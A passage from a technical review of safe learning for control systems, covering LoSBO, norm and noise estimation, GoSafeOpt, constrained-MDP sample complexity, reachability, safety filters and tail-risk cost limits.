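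Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on this norm when no violation is tolerable. Trial and error cannot determine B or β either, because the first trial already has to be safe.

### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit

Their alternative is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It keeps SafeOpt's way of choosing trials but certifies settings without using the Gaussian process. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

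y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′, so f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. If the seed is safe and the limits E and L are correct, no trial falls below the threshold h. The guarantee has no δ because it doesn't depend on probability.

In the robot-arm example from the first section, a sensor error of up to 1 cm would reduce the certified radius from 0.3 to 0.25 units. β now affects only which safe setting the learner tries next, so an engineer can adjust it freely, even during the run.

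LoSBO had the best final performance in the table, ahead of SafeOpt with the correct norm, probably partly because it can use an optimistic β without risking a violation. But SafeOpt's proof that the learner eventually explores everything it can reach doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen. LoSBO also makes poor use of repeated readings at the same setting. SafeOpt averages them to reduce its uncertainty, whereas a second reading helps LoSBO only if it is higher than the first.

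In the LoSBO experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L by measuring the slope of each artificial function on a fine grid, including the unsafe parts, and adding 10%. This gave LoSBO an advantage that an engineer would lack. For real machines, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that L could come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. It cannot come from trials on the machine, because those trials would have to be safe before L was known. Stenger and colleagues say that finding a valid L is "not trivial" in practice, and Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider it about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm.

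They also give an example in which a tiny change in a controller has an enormous effect. Suppose each time step multiplies a machine's distance from its target by a factor a. After 100,000 steps, a = 0.9999 has reduced the distance to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value, while a = 1.0001 has increased it about 22,000 times. Any L large enough to cover this change is far too cautious for the stable settings. The steepest slopes often lie at the edge of stability, where the drone in the earlier experiment crashed and where engineers have the least data.

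The noise limit can fail too. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so it will eventually exceed any E. If E is two standard deviations, about 2.3% of readings are too high by more than E, and a run of 20 trials has about a 37% chance of containing at least one. Such a reading need not cause a violation, but it means LoSBO's guarantee is again only probabilistic. With E at four standard deviations, the chance falls to about 0.06%, but the safe set is smaller.

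Even so, L and E are easier to defend than B. An engineer can ask a colleague whether raising the gain by one unit could reduce clearance by more than 20 cm, and a sensor's data sheet may state its largest error. The engineer has no comparable way to check an RKHS norm of 10.

### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to learn it, but data alone give only a lower bound. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the smoothest function through a set of exact readings has a norm no larger than that of the true function. The true function could have a narrow spike between two readings, which would raise its norm without affecting the data. Any upper bound therefore needs an assumption about how the function behaves between readings.

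*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm bound B by sampling. The algorithm generates thousands of random functions that all fit the readings so far but vary elsewhere, averages their norms, and adds a margin because the sample is finite. In an example with a true norm of 1, B fell from 5.71 after 5 readings to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the learner became less cautious as it collected data. On a real Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced on a rotating arm, the algorithm had no failures in 15 trials.

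The margin is valid only if the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the real norm is very large, there are few readings and the random functions have small weights. In one test they deliberately made the weights too small. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt, with a norm set too low, did not. But with such small weights the proven bound means little, and safety depends on a neural network that also estimates the norm.

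The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with the scenario approach, a technique from control engineering that draws many random examples and picks a bound covering all or nearly all of them. A theorem limits the chance that a new example from the same source exceeds the bound. Their algorithm draws 1,000 random functions, ranks them by norm, and can discard almost 80 of the largest norms before taking the next largest as B. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the readings, so exploration in a region where the function is smooth isn't slowed by roughness elsewhere.

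Unlike PACSBO, this method has a safety theorem. With confidence of at least 1 − κ, all trials are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the permitted chance of underestimating the norm. The experiments used κ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so the theorem guaranteed only about an 89% chance of a run without violations. In practice, the algorithm underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 artificial functions, well below the permitted 10%. On a function with a true norm of 5, it stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt did not find that setting in time with the norm set to 25, and it broke the safety limit with the norm set to 1. The algorithm also tuned a real Furuta pendulum for 30 trials without a failure.

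The theorem assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same random source as the norms of the 1,000 samples. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernels, much like the samples, so the test largely satisfied this assumption by construction. A real pendulum's function is not generated this way. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function, and argue that guessing B in advance does too. Unlike such a guess, their method uses data, but it still requires a belief that cannot be checked against the data.

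Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm by extrapolation rather than with random functions. As the readings get denser, the norm of the smoothest function through them rises towards the true norm, and for many kernels theory predicts the shape of this rise. For example, if the squared norm goes from 3 to 3.5 to 3.75 as the spacing halves each time, its limit is probably 4, which makes the norm 2. The method requires noise-free readings, a function somewhat smoother than the kernel demands, and safe access to the function at every point where it takes a reading. These conditions can hold when an engineer wants to replace a slow control program with a fast approximation, because running the slow program on a computer is safe. They do not hold for a machine whose safe settings are still unknown.

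### Bounds on the noise from random samples

Even with a correct norm, a confidence bound can fail because the noise is worse than the proof assumes. Most proofs require large errors to be at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution of fixed width. Radar readings and network delays often have more extreme errors, and on real machines the noise may depend on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) applies the scenario approach to this problem. Before each update, the algorithm draws m random errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as the limit on the new reading's error.

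For one measured quantity, the number of samples m must satisfy (1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²) at trial t, where ν is the permitted chance that a reading's error exceeds its limit. The factor 1/t² keeps the total chance of an unlucky set of samples below κ, however many trials are run. With ν and κ both at 0.01, the algorithm needs 508 samples at the first trial and 1,104 at the twentieth. A computer generates these samples, so they are easy to obtain. But ν applies to each reading separately, so over 20 independent readings the chance that at least one error exceeds its limit can reach 18%.

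The method handles many kinds of noise with the same few lines of code, as long as there is a noise model to sample from. It still assumes a safe seed and a known RKHS norm, and the known norm is the most disputed assumption.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more general limit of such methods: a scenario bound covers new cases drawn from the sampled distribution, but it does not by itself certify a fixed machine that was not drawn from that distribution. The paper's own method covers a fixed machine by assuming that the difference between the machine and its model has a bounded RKHS norm.

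### The first action

All these methods also start from a safe seed. An agent without one may face a choice that no algorithm can make safely. Suppose it has two levers, A and B, one of which gives a reward of 1 each time it is pulled, while the other destroys the agent. The agent has no data, and nobody has told it which lever is which.

Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers, A or B, and one of them will destroy it. Let p be the probability that its algorithm pulls A first. The agent is destroyed with probability p if A is the deadly lever, and with probability 1 − p if B is. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee better than an even chance of surviving the first pull. With ten levers of which only one is safe, the best possible guarantee is a 10% chance. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no information about which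 levers are safe.

If the agent can also wait, and knows that waiting is safe, it has a safe seed with one element. Waiting keeps the agent alive, but if it reveals nothing about the levers, the agent has to wait forever or gamble. To make progress safely, the agent also needs a way to infer from safe experience whether untried actions are safe, as a Lipschitz constant allows for a robot's gains. Nothing allows that inference for the levers, so the agent would need a sensor that detects danger from a distance, a simulator, or someone who knows the answer.

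A prior belief can replace the guarantee with a known risk. If A was safe in 990 of 1,000 similar machines, pulling A first carries about a 1% risk, provided this machine is like the others. These records are also outside help, because they come from risks taken on other machines. A safe seed usually comes from such experience, and it can be wrong if the new case differs from the earlier ones. For example, brain stimulation settings that are safe for one patient can be unsafe for another.

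### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) proves that agents meeting one popular standard of cleverness fail to avoid traps. The standard is asymptotic optimality, which means that the value of an agent's behaviour eventually approaches the best value available from its current situation. If an agent meets this standard in every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones, then under an assumption about the real environment it ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

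The argument extends the lever example. Suppose the agent has never pulled a certain lever, which would destroy it. The environments a computer could simulate include one that looks exactly the same until someone pulls the lever, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell from its experience which of the two it is in. To be asymptotically optimal in the rewarding environment, it must eventually pull the lever, so it also pulls it in the deadly one. It avoids this only if it loses the ability to pull the lever, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

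The assumption about the real environment is roughly that the agent never reaches a position where it can earn almost the maximum reward indefinitely and so has no reason to look for anything better. The definition of optimality does not prevent the agent's destruction. Once the agent is destroyed, no action could earn more, so its behaviour counts as optimal from then on.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and few engineers need an agent that succeeds in every computable environment. The result doesn't apply to SafeOpt, which is guaranteed only to find the best setting it can reach from the seed. The theorem shows that some such restriction is necessary, because an agent that rules out no possibilities has to test the fatal ones too.

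Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues argue that this habit has misled research on exploration. They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor act in its place. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions, and they prove that its performance eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's. Mentee never has to try an action that the mentor would avoid, but if the mentor takes foolish risks, Mentee is exposed to them too.

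### Asking for help

Having a mentor act for the agent is impractical if it happens often, so the agent needs to know when it can stop asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study this question in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The agent tries to maximise this chance and come close to the mentor's while rarely asking for help.

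If the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm provably either keeps asking the mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose every situation has its own right answer, and the agent guesses in 100 unfamiliar situations, where each guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. If each wrong guess carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agent has about a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of avoiding catastrophe.

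The result changes if the mentor's rule is simple enough that an ordinary learner could learn it when mistakes do no lasting harm. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for such cases. As the run gets longer, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero, and so does the gap between its performance and the mentor's. For example, the mentor may brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. Once the agent has seen the mentor brake at 20 metres and drive on at 30, it needs help only between those distances, and each further answer narrows the range.

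The algorithm also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss that grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two. This is another Lipschitz assumption, here about how far advice transfers. It lets the agent act on its own when the mentor has taken the proposed action in a nearby situation, and ask otherwise. If the agent measures similarity badly, for example because its camera cannot distinguish a wet road from a dry one, it will act on its own where it should have asked.

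A mentor therefore replaces some of the prior knowledge that SafeOpt needs, but the agent still depends on someone who already knows how to act safely. The mentor also has to answer in time. The car in the first section hits the wall less than a second after it passes the 15-metre mark, so a mentor who takes ten seconds to reply can help only if the car asks much earlier or already knows a safe way to wait.

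## What does caution cost in reward, time and computation?

An engineer who doubts a constant can assume a more pessimistic value, but this may stop the learner altogether, as an inflated RKHS norm did with SafeOpt. Even when every assumption is right, caution reduces reward or adds time or computation.

### A better region beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose a controller has a single gain. The safety margin is the safety measurement minus the threshold, so a negative margin is a violation.

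| Gain | Safety margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The margin changes by 1 per unit of gain, so the Lipschitz constant L is 1. Starting from a gain of 0 with noise-free readings, SafeOpt certifies every gain up to 1 and settles at 1, where the reward is 0.6. A gain of 2 is also safe and gives a reward of 1, but SafeOpt never tries it.

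More trials would not get SafeOpt across the gap. To certify a gain on the far side, it needs a tested gain whose margin is at least L times the distance between the two. But the margin is negative at 1.25, which lies between them, so the margin at any tested gain must be less than L times the distance to 1.25, and the far side is further away still. SafeOpt therefore cannot jump over an unsafe point if its Lipschitz constant is valid. With two or more gains to tune, it may find a way around the gap if the safe regions connect.

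*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps by intervening during a trial. SafeOpt chooses the gains and evaluates the result only after the trial ends. But a robot's trial takes several seconds, so a computer can monitor the robot's state and switch to a fallback policy before anything breaks, which makes settings that might be unsafe worth trying.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state. It then explores combinations of settings and starting states to learn which settings can keep the robot safe when it starts in a given state. Finally, it tries settings outside the certified set and switches to a fallback policy if the robot reaches the border of the known recoverable states. If a trial ends without a switch, the setting is safe, and SafeOpt can start exploring around it.

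Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum. It spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second. In the third, the fallback policy cut most trials short, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. They also ran a constrained Bayesian optimiser that avoids likely violations but does not forbid them. In two runs it found a similar controller after 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe had used 120 trials before it began to search beyond the first safe region. Part of this difference arises because the constrained optimiser's model assumed a length-scale ten times as long, which speeds up exploration.

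Baumann and colleagues' guarantee that GoSafe finds the best safe controller holds only if that controller's whole trajectory stays away from the border of the recoverable states. A controller that brings the system near this border before it settles may be safe, but GoSafe will interrupt it every time.

### Collecting fallback policies along the way

GoSafe's second stage needs a grid over settings and states together, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes this stage. If a trial with setting *a* was safe from start to finish, then *a* is a safe fallback from every state the robot passed through, because the robot's future depends only on its present state. Ordinary SafeOpt trials therefore produce a long list of states, each with a working fallback.

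When GoSafeOpt tries an uncertified setting, it lets the trial continue from state x only while the list contains a setting a, recorded at state x′, with

l(a) ≥ L(‖x − x′‖ + Ξ).

Here l(a) is the lower bound on the safety margin of a, L now limits how fast the margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. Suppose a keeps at least 5 cm of clearance, the clearance changes by at most 2 cm for each centimetre of difference in position, and Ξ is 0.5 cm. The check then allows the robot to be up to 2 cm from the recorded state. The term Ξ ensures that the robot is still close enough for a fallback to work when the check first fails.

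With probability at least 1 − δ, all trials are safe, including those that the fallback interrupts. The proof requires a safety limit that applies at each moment, such as a minimum distance. It would not work for a limit on a quantity that accumulates over the trial, because the uncertified setting could add to that quantity before the switch and the fallback could then push it past the limit.

Sukhija and colleagues tuned a simulated Franka arm to reach a target, in 20 runs of 200 trials. A grid search, feasible only in simulation, confirmed that the safe settings formed separate regions. SafeOpt barely improved on its initial policy, while GoSafeOpt ended very close to the best setting on the grid. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. GoSafeOpt's failures happened during its ordinary SafeOpt steps, which suggests that the new region was harder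 to explore safely than the one it started in. In a path-following task with four parameters, GoSafeOpt had no violations. The constrained optimiser that permits violations performed about as well but averaged more than 15.

The real arm had to follow a path beside a wall. GoSafeOpt tuned its stiffness in three directions, each between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, starting from 0.6. Three runs of 50 trials produced no violations, and the final controller tracked the path better than both the manufacturer's controller and the one that a version of SafeOpt found. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so the improvement may come from taking larger steps within one region. Two of the three stiffness values ended at the upper limit of 1.2, so better settings may lie outside the permitted range.

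### Forbidding small violations takes more data

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, measured how much extra data a strict limit requires. They studied constrained Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and a budget d on the expected discounted cost. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step. The learner must return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best policy that respects the budget. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may also exceed the budget by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs

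- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility;
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples for strict feasibility.

The first number is the same as for a problem with no safety limit. The second depends on the slack ζ, which is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest policy. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do substantially better.

The slack matters because a learner with imperfect estimates has to aim below the budget. It can reach a cost Δ below the budget d by using the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. Each of those episodes may lose up to 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the margin can reduce reward by up to Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)). Keeping this loss below ε limits the margin to ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the learner's cost estimates must be that accurate. With γ = 0.99, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, the permitted error is 0.1, compared with about 1 under relaxed feasibility,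 and this tenfold increase in accuracy takes 100 times the data.

The table gives this ratio for γ = 0.99, where the total cost can be at most 100.

| Slack ζ | Samples for a strict limit, relative to a relaxed one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 times |
| 10 | 100 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times |

An engineer can reduce the data needed by finding a safer policy or raising the budget, since both increase the slack. The learner does not need to know ζ beforehand. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2, although this takes more samples when ζ is small. The factor 1/ζ² also appears when the goal is a high long-run average reward instead of a discounted total, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025).

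These bounds assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner asks about, including fatal ones. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent must act in real episodes of H steps, and needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. Strict feasibility again multiplies the data needed by (H/ζ)², the square of the ratio of the largest possible total to the slack, so learning from real episodes does not increase this factor.

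In both papers, "strict" describes only the returned policy. Liu and colleagues return a policy that chooses at random among all the policies used during training, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. Half the training episodes could use policies above the budget, as long as the other half use policies far enough below it. Keeping every training policy within budget is harder. The version of LB-SGD that does so has a bound that grows as 1/ε⁶ instead of 1/ε², but it also uses a different kind of policy, so caution does not explain the whole difference.

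### Computing power and the number of dimensions

A Gaussian process needs 1,000 times as much computation to handle ten times as many readings. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce that computation. This growth hardly matters for 50 trials on a robot arm, but it does for a rover that takes thousands of readings or a small processor on board a machine. Faster implementations exist, but Baumann and colleagues note that they do not fundamentally change the growth. Averaging nearby readings instead of using a Gaussian process, as Murali and colleagues do in CoLSAFE-MDP, avoids this growth.

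Adding parameters is a more serious problem. SafeOpt's grid for the drone's two gains had 100 values per gain, or 10,000 points, but the same grid for six gains would have a trillion. A coarser grid has fewer points but can stop the learner from exploring. Three values for each of ten parameters between 0 and 1 still make 59,049 combinations, and neighbouring ones are 0.5 apart. A reading that certifies only settings within 0.3 of the tested one would certify no other point on that grid. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports that safe optimisers may struggle to expand their safe sets above ten parameters for this reason. Searching along one line at a time, as at SwissFEL, has worked with up to 40 parameters.

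Computing the viability kernel exactly requires a grid over states instead of settings. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, starts by setting the value of each grid point to its safety margin. It then works backwards in time, lowering a point's value at each step if the best action under the worst disturbance leads to a smaller margin. If a state's final value is zero or less, the disturbance can force a failure from that state within the chosen time.

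A Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculation traditionally took minutes or hours, so engineers did it once and stored the result, which became invalid if the wind or the obstacles changed. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, present a program fast enough to repeat the calculation while the robot moves. On one workstation graphics processor, it solves a pursuit problem with four state variables and 31 grid points per variable in 16 milliseconds.

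Each further state variable still multiplies the number of grid points by 31. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of points, the same program would need half a second for five variables, 15 seconds for six and 8 minutes for seven. It would need about 400,000 years for a seven-joint arm, which has 14 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint. Faster processors help with small problems, but they make only a few more variables feasible.

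Neural networks can approximate the value function without a grid. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained such networks for a quadrotor with 13 state variables and for a 40-variable test system. A network may label an unsafe state as safe. To reduce this risk, their method computes two value estimates for each training state, one from the network's own predictions and one from simulating the system several steps ahead, and trains on the lower of the two. Such errors become less likely but remain possible, so the user saves computation but loses the certainty that the exact method was meant to provide.

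### When a filter changes the learner's actions

A safety filter can also interfere with learning. If the learner proposes one action and the machine carries out another, the resulting reward provides little information about the proposed action. A policy that doesn't account for the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action. In a car, for example, the filter may repeatedly steer away from a wall while the policy steers back toward it, causing an oscillation that engineers call chattering. Many researchers have concluded that filters hinder learning and limit how good the final policy can be.

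*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter has no such effect on the final policy. The method treats the filter as part of the environment and keeps it in place during both training and use.

A policy trained with a safety filter can earn more reward than one that has the filter added after training. Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase can move left for a reward of 1, stay for no reward, or move right for a reward of 5 but fall down the stairs. A policy trained without a filter or a penalty for falling may learn to move right. If an engineer then adds a filter that replaces "right" with "stay", the robot stands still and earns nothing. A policy trained with the filter learns that proposing "right" earns nothing and "left" earns 1, so it chooses "left", the best safe action.

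### Why a perfect filter costs no final reward

Oh and colleagues start with a Markov decision process and a set of failure states. The agent must maximise its expected discounted reward among policies that avoid failure forever with probability one. Let Ω be the viability kernel for this random system, which is the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent can always remain, whatever the random outcomes. For a state s in Ω, let A_safe(s) be the set of safe actions, meaning those for which every possible next state is also in Ω.

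A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into the action φ(s, a) that the machine carries out. It has two properties in every state of Ω:

1. φ(s, a) is always in A_safe(s).
2. If a is already in A_safe(s), then φ(s, a) = a.

The first property makes the filter safe, and the second makes it the least restrictive one possible. The filtered problem is the Markov decision process the learner experiences, in which proposing action a leads to the reward and next state of executing φ(s, a).

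The theorem assumes that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. It has three parts:

- The agent never leaves Ω during training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem.
- If a policy is within ε of the best value in the filtered problem, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best policy that never fails.

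The first part follows step by step from the filter's first property. The second part holds because the filtered problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, but the algorithm's usual conditions, such as trying enough different actions, must still be met in that problem.

For the third part, let V(s) be the highest value the agent can achieve from state s. In the filtered problem it satisfies

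V(s) = max over all actions a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]},

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). (Strictly, the proof uses a supremum, since there may be no single best action.) In the original problem with the safety requirement, the equation is

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]}.

The first property means that φ(s, a) is always a safe action, and the second means that every safe action equals φ(s, a) for some action a. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal. The policy also earns the same reward in the filtered problem as in the real one with the filter running, which completes the proof.

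The choice of replacement for an unsafe action doesn't affect the best achievable reward, but it can matter a lot if someone later removes the filter. If the filter at the staircase replaced "right" with "left", proposing "right" would also earn a reward of 1, and the learner would have no reason to avoid it. If it then proposed "right" without the filter, the robot would fall. The penalty in CBF-RL is meant to prevent this.

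### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a target without touching any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. The car's sensors give 72 readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for an exact filter, so they first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe.

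They built two filters from these. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can stop safely. They trained soft actor-critic with each filter and compared it with Constrained Policy Optimization and with unfiltered soft actor-critic, whose episodes ended at any violation. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

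| Filter | Violations in training | Final return, Goal | Final return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based | None | About equal to unfiltered | Clearly higher than unfiltered |
| Value-based | Some, but fewer than either unfiltered method | About equal to unfiltered | About equal to unfiltered |

Constrained Policy Optimization earned much less reward than the other methods in the same number of steps. With longer training, it caught up on Goal but still earned less than the rollout-based filter on Circle.

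On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned faster than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed leads an unfiltered car to crash into the wall, while the filter keeps the car on the track, where it collects useful data. On Goal, where the shortest path often avoids every obstacle, the advantage was smaller. At least on these tasks, a filter need not slow learning or reduce the final reward.

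### What the filter has to know

The theorem assumes that the filter uses the largest safe set, which exact methods can find only for systems with up to about six state variables. Using a smaller set can lower the best possible reward, and the theorem does not bound this loss. If the filter at the staircase also blocked "left", the best possible reward would drop from 1 to 0. The rollout-based filter is more restrictive than a perfect one, because it rejects any action after which its fallback policy cannot stop the car within 100 steps. It still matched the unfiltered reward, so a filter need not be perfect on easy tasks, but the result could differ on a task whose best policy runs close to the limit.

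The theorem also holds only if disturbances have a known maximum. If a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong, even with a tiny probability, no action is certain to keep the next state in Ω, so the safe set is empty.

A filter that learns while it operates, such as the one in RL-CBF, breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed filter. The theorem can apply once the filter stops changing, but only if the filter is perfect by then. The theorem does not conflict with the sample bounds of Vaswani and colleagues, because much of the data in those bounds goes into finding out which policies are safe, whereas Oh and colleagues assume a perfect filter that has this information built in from the start.

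The theorem does not cover how long training takes, and Oh and colleagues leave learning speed to future work. A learner could converge to the best safe policy but take far too long to be practical on a real machine. The faster learning on Circle is encouraging, but it comes from one task.

The filters also needed training. The team trained the fallback policy in a simulator for two million steps, at least 13 times as long as any filtered agent's training, and the reported violations exclude failures from this stage. They then tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, a comparison that depends on some violations occurring. The rollout-based filter also uses the simulator to check every proposed action, so its perfect record depends on an accurate model of the car. For a machine without such a simulator, the designer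 would have to collect the filter's data on the machine itself, where failures cause real damage.

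## Is a limit on average cost enough?

Limits on expected cost are popular partly because a learner can work towards them without the prior knowledge that certified sets and safety filters need. But expected cost is an average over many episodes, and an engineer may care about the cost of each one.

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost per episode is 25. A policy that is safe throughout 99 episodes and unsafe at every step of the hundredth has an average cost of 10, well within the limit. It would still meet the limit if one in every 40 episodes were unsafe at every step.

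Rare disasters also make the average hard to measure. If each episode has a 1% chance of disaster, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none, and the measured average is then 0 instead of 10. An algorithm that runs 30 episodes between updates of its Lagrange multiplier encounters no disaster in about three rounds out of four. After each of those rounds it lowers the multiplier, which pushes the policy toward more risk.

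### Limiting the worst episodes

A designer can instead limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. The table gives it for the policy above.

| Episodes included | Average cost |
|---|---|
| All | 10 |
| Worst 50% | 20 |
| Worst 10% | 100 |
| Worst 1% | 1,000 |

With a budget of 25, a limit on the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes rules this policy out, but the same limit on the worst half does not. A tail limit also restricts how often episodes go over budget. If the worst 1% of episodes cost at most 25 on average, then at most 1% of all episodes can cost more than 25. If more did, every episode in the worst 1% would cost more than 25, and so would their average.

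A limit on the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes can still allow even rarer disasters. If one episode in 10,000 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, that average is only 10. Tail limits like this also take more data, because only 100 of every 10,000 episodes are in the worst 1%. At a minute per episode, a robot arm would take about a week to run all 10,000. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier algorithm, RAMU, that uses risk measures of this general kind. RAMU performed well on simulated control tasks but has no formal safety guarantee.

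### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

A learner changes its policy as it trains, so a guarantee may also average over policies. Let J_c(π_k) be the expected cost of the policy in episode k, and d the budget. Many proofs for multiplier methods bound the total

Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)

over K episodes. This total is the weak regret for the constraint. Policies below the budget contribute negative terms, which can cancel the positive terms from policies above it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the one before. They use the strong regret instead, which counts only the excesses:

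Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

The earlier toy example of a lagging multiplier shows the difference between weak and strong regret. With a budget of 25, the policies in one cycle have costs of 35, 25, 15, 15, 25 and 35. Their weak regret is zero and their strong regret is 20. After 100 cycles, the weak regret is still zero, but the strong regret is 2,000.

To stop the cycling, Müller and colleagues reward the policy for randomness and pull the multiplier λ towards zero at every update:

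λ_new = (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d),

where η is the step size and τ sets the strength of the pull. The algorithm also keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. In the toy example, with η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the pull alone shrinks the swings by about 5% per round. But it also moves the point where they settle. The multiplier stays constant only when J_c − d = τλ, so the cost settles at 26 instead of 25. The algorithm therefore needs a smaller τ for longer runs, which makes the damping weaker.

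Müller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the strong regret grows no faster than about K^0.93. The average excess per episode therefore tends to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the bound on it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would allow 38% of the first million episodes to exceed the budget by 1 or more. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method that has a much better bound, about √K, but requires more computation.

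In simulations of a small random problem with five states and five actions, the standard multiplier method kept swinging past the limit throughout, while the new method's swings died down. A larger step size made the standard method's swings faster but no smaller. Yet the standard method had the lower weak regret, so ranking the methods by that measure would have put the less safe one first. Müller and colleagues chose the new method's settings by experiment. With the theorem's settings, the method would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

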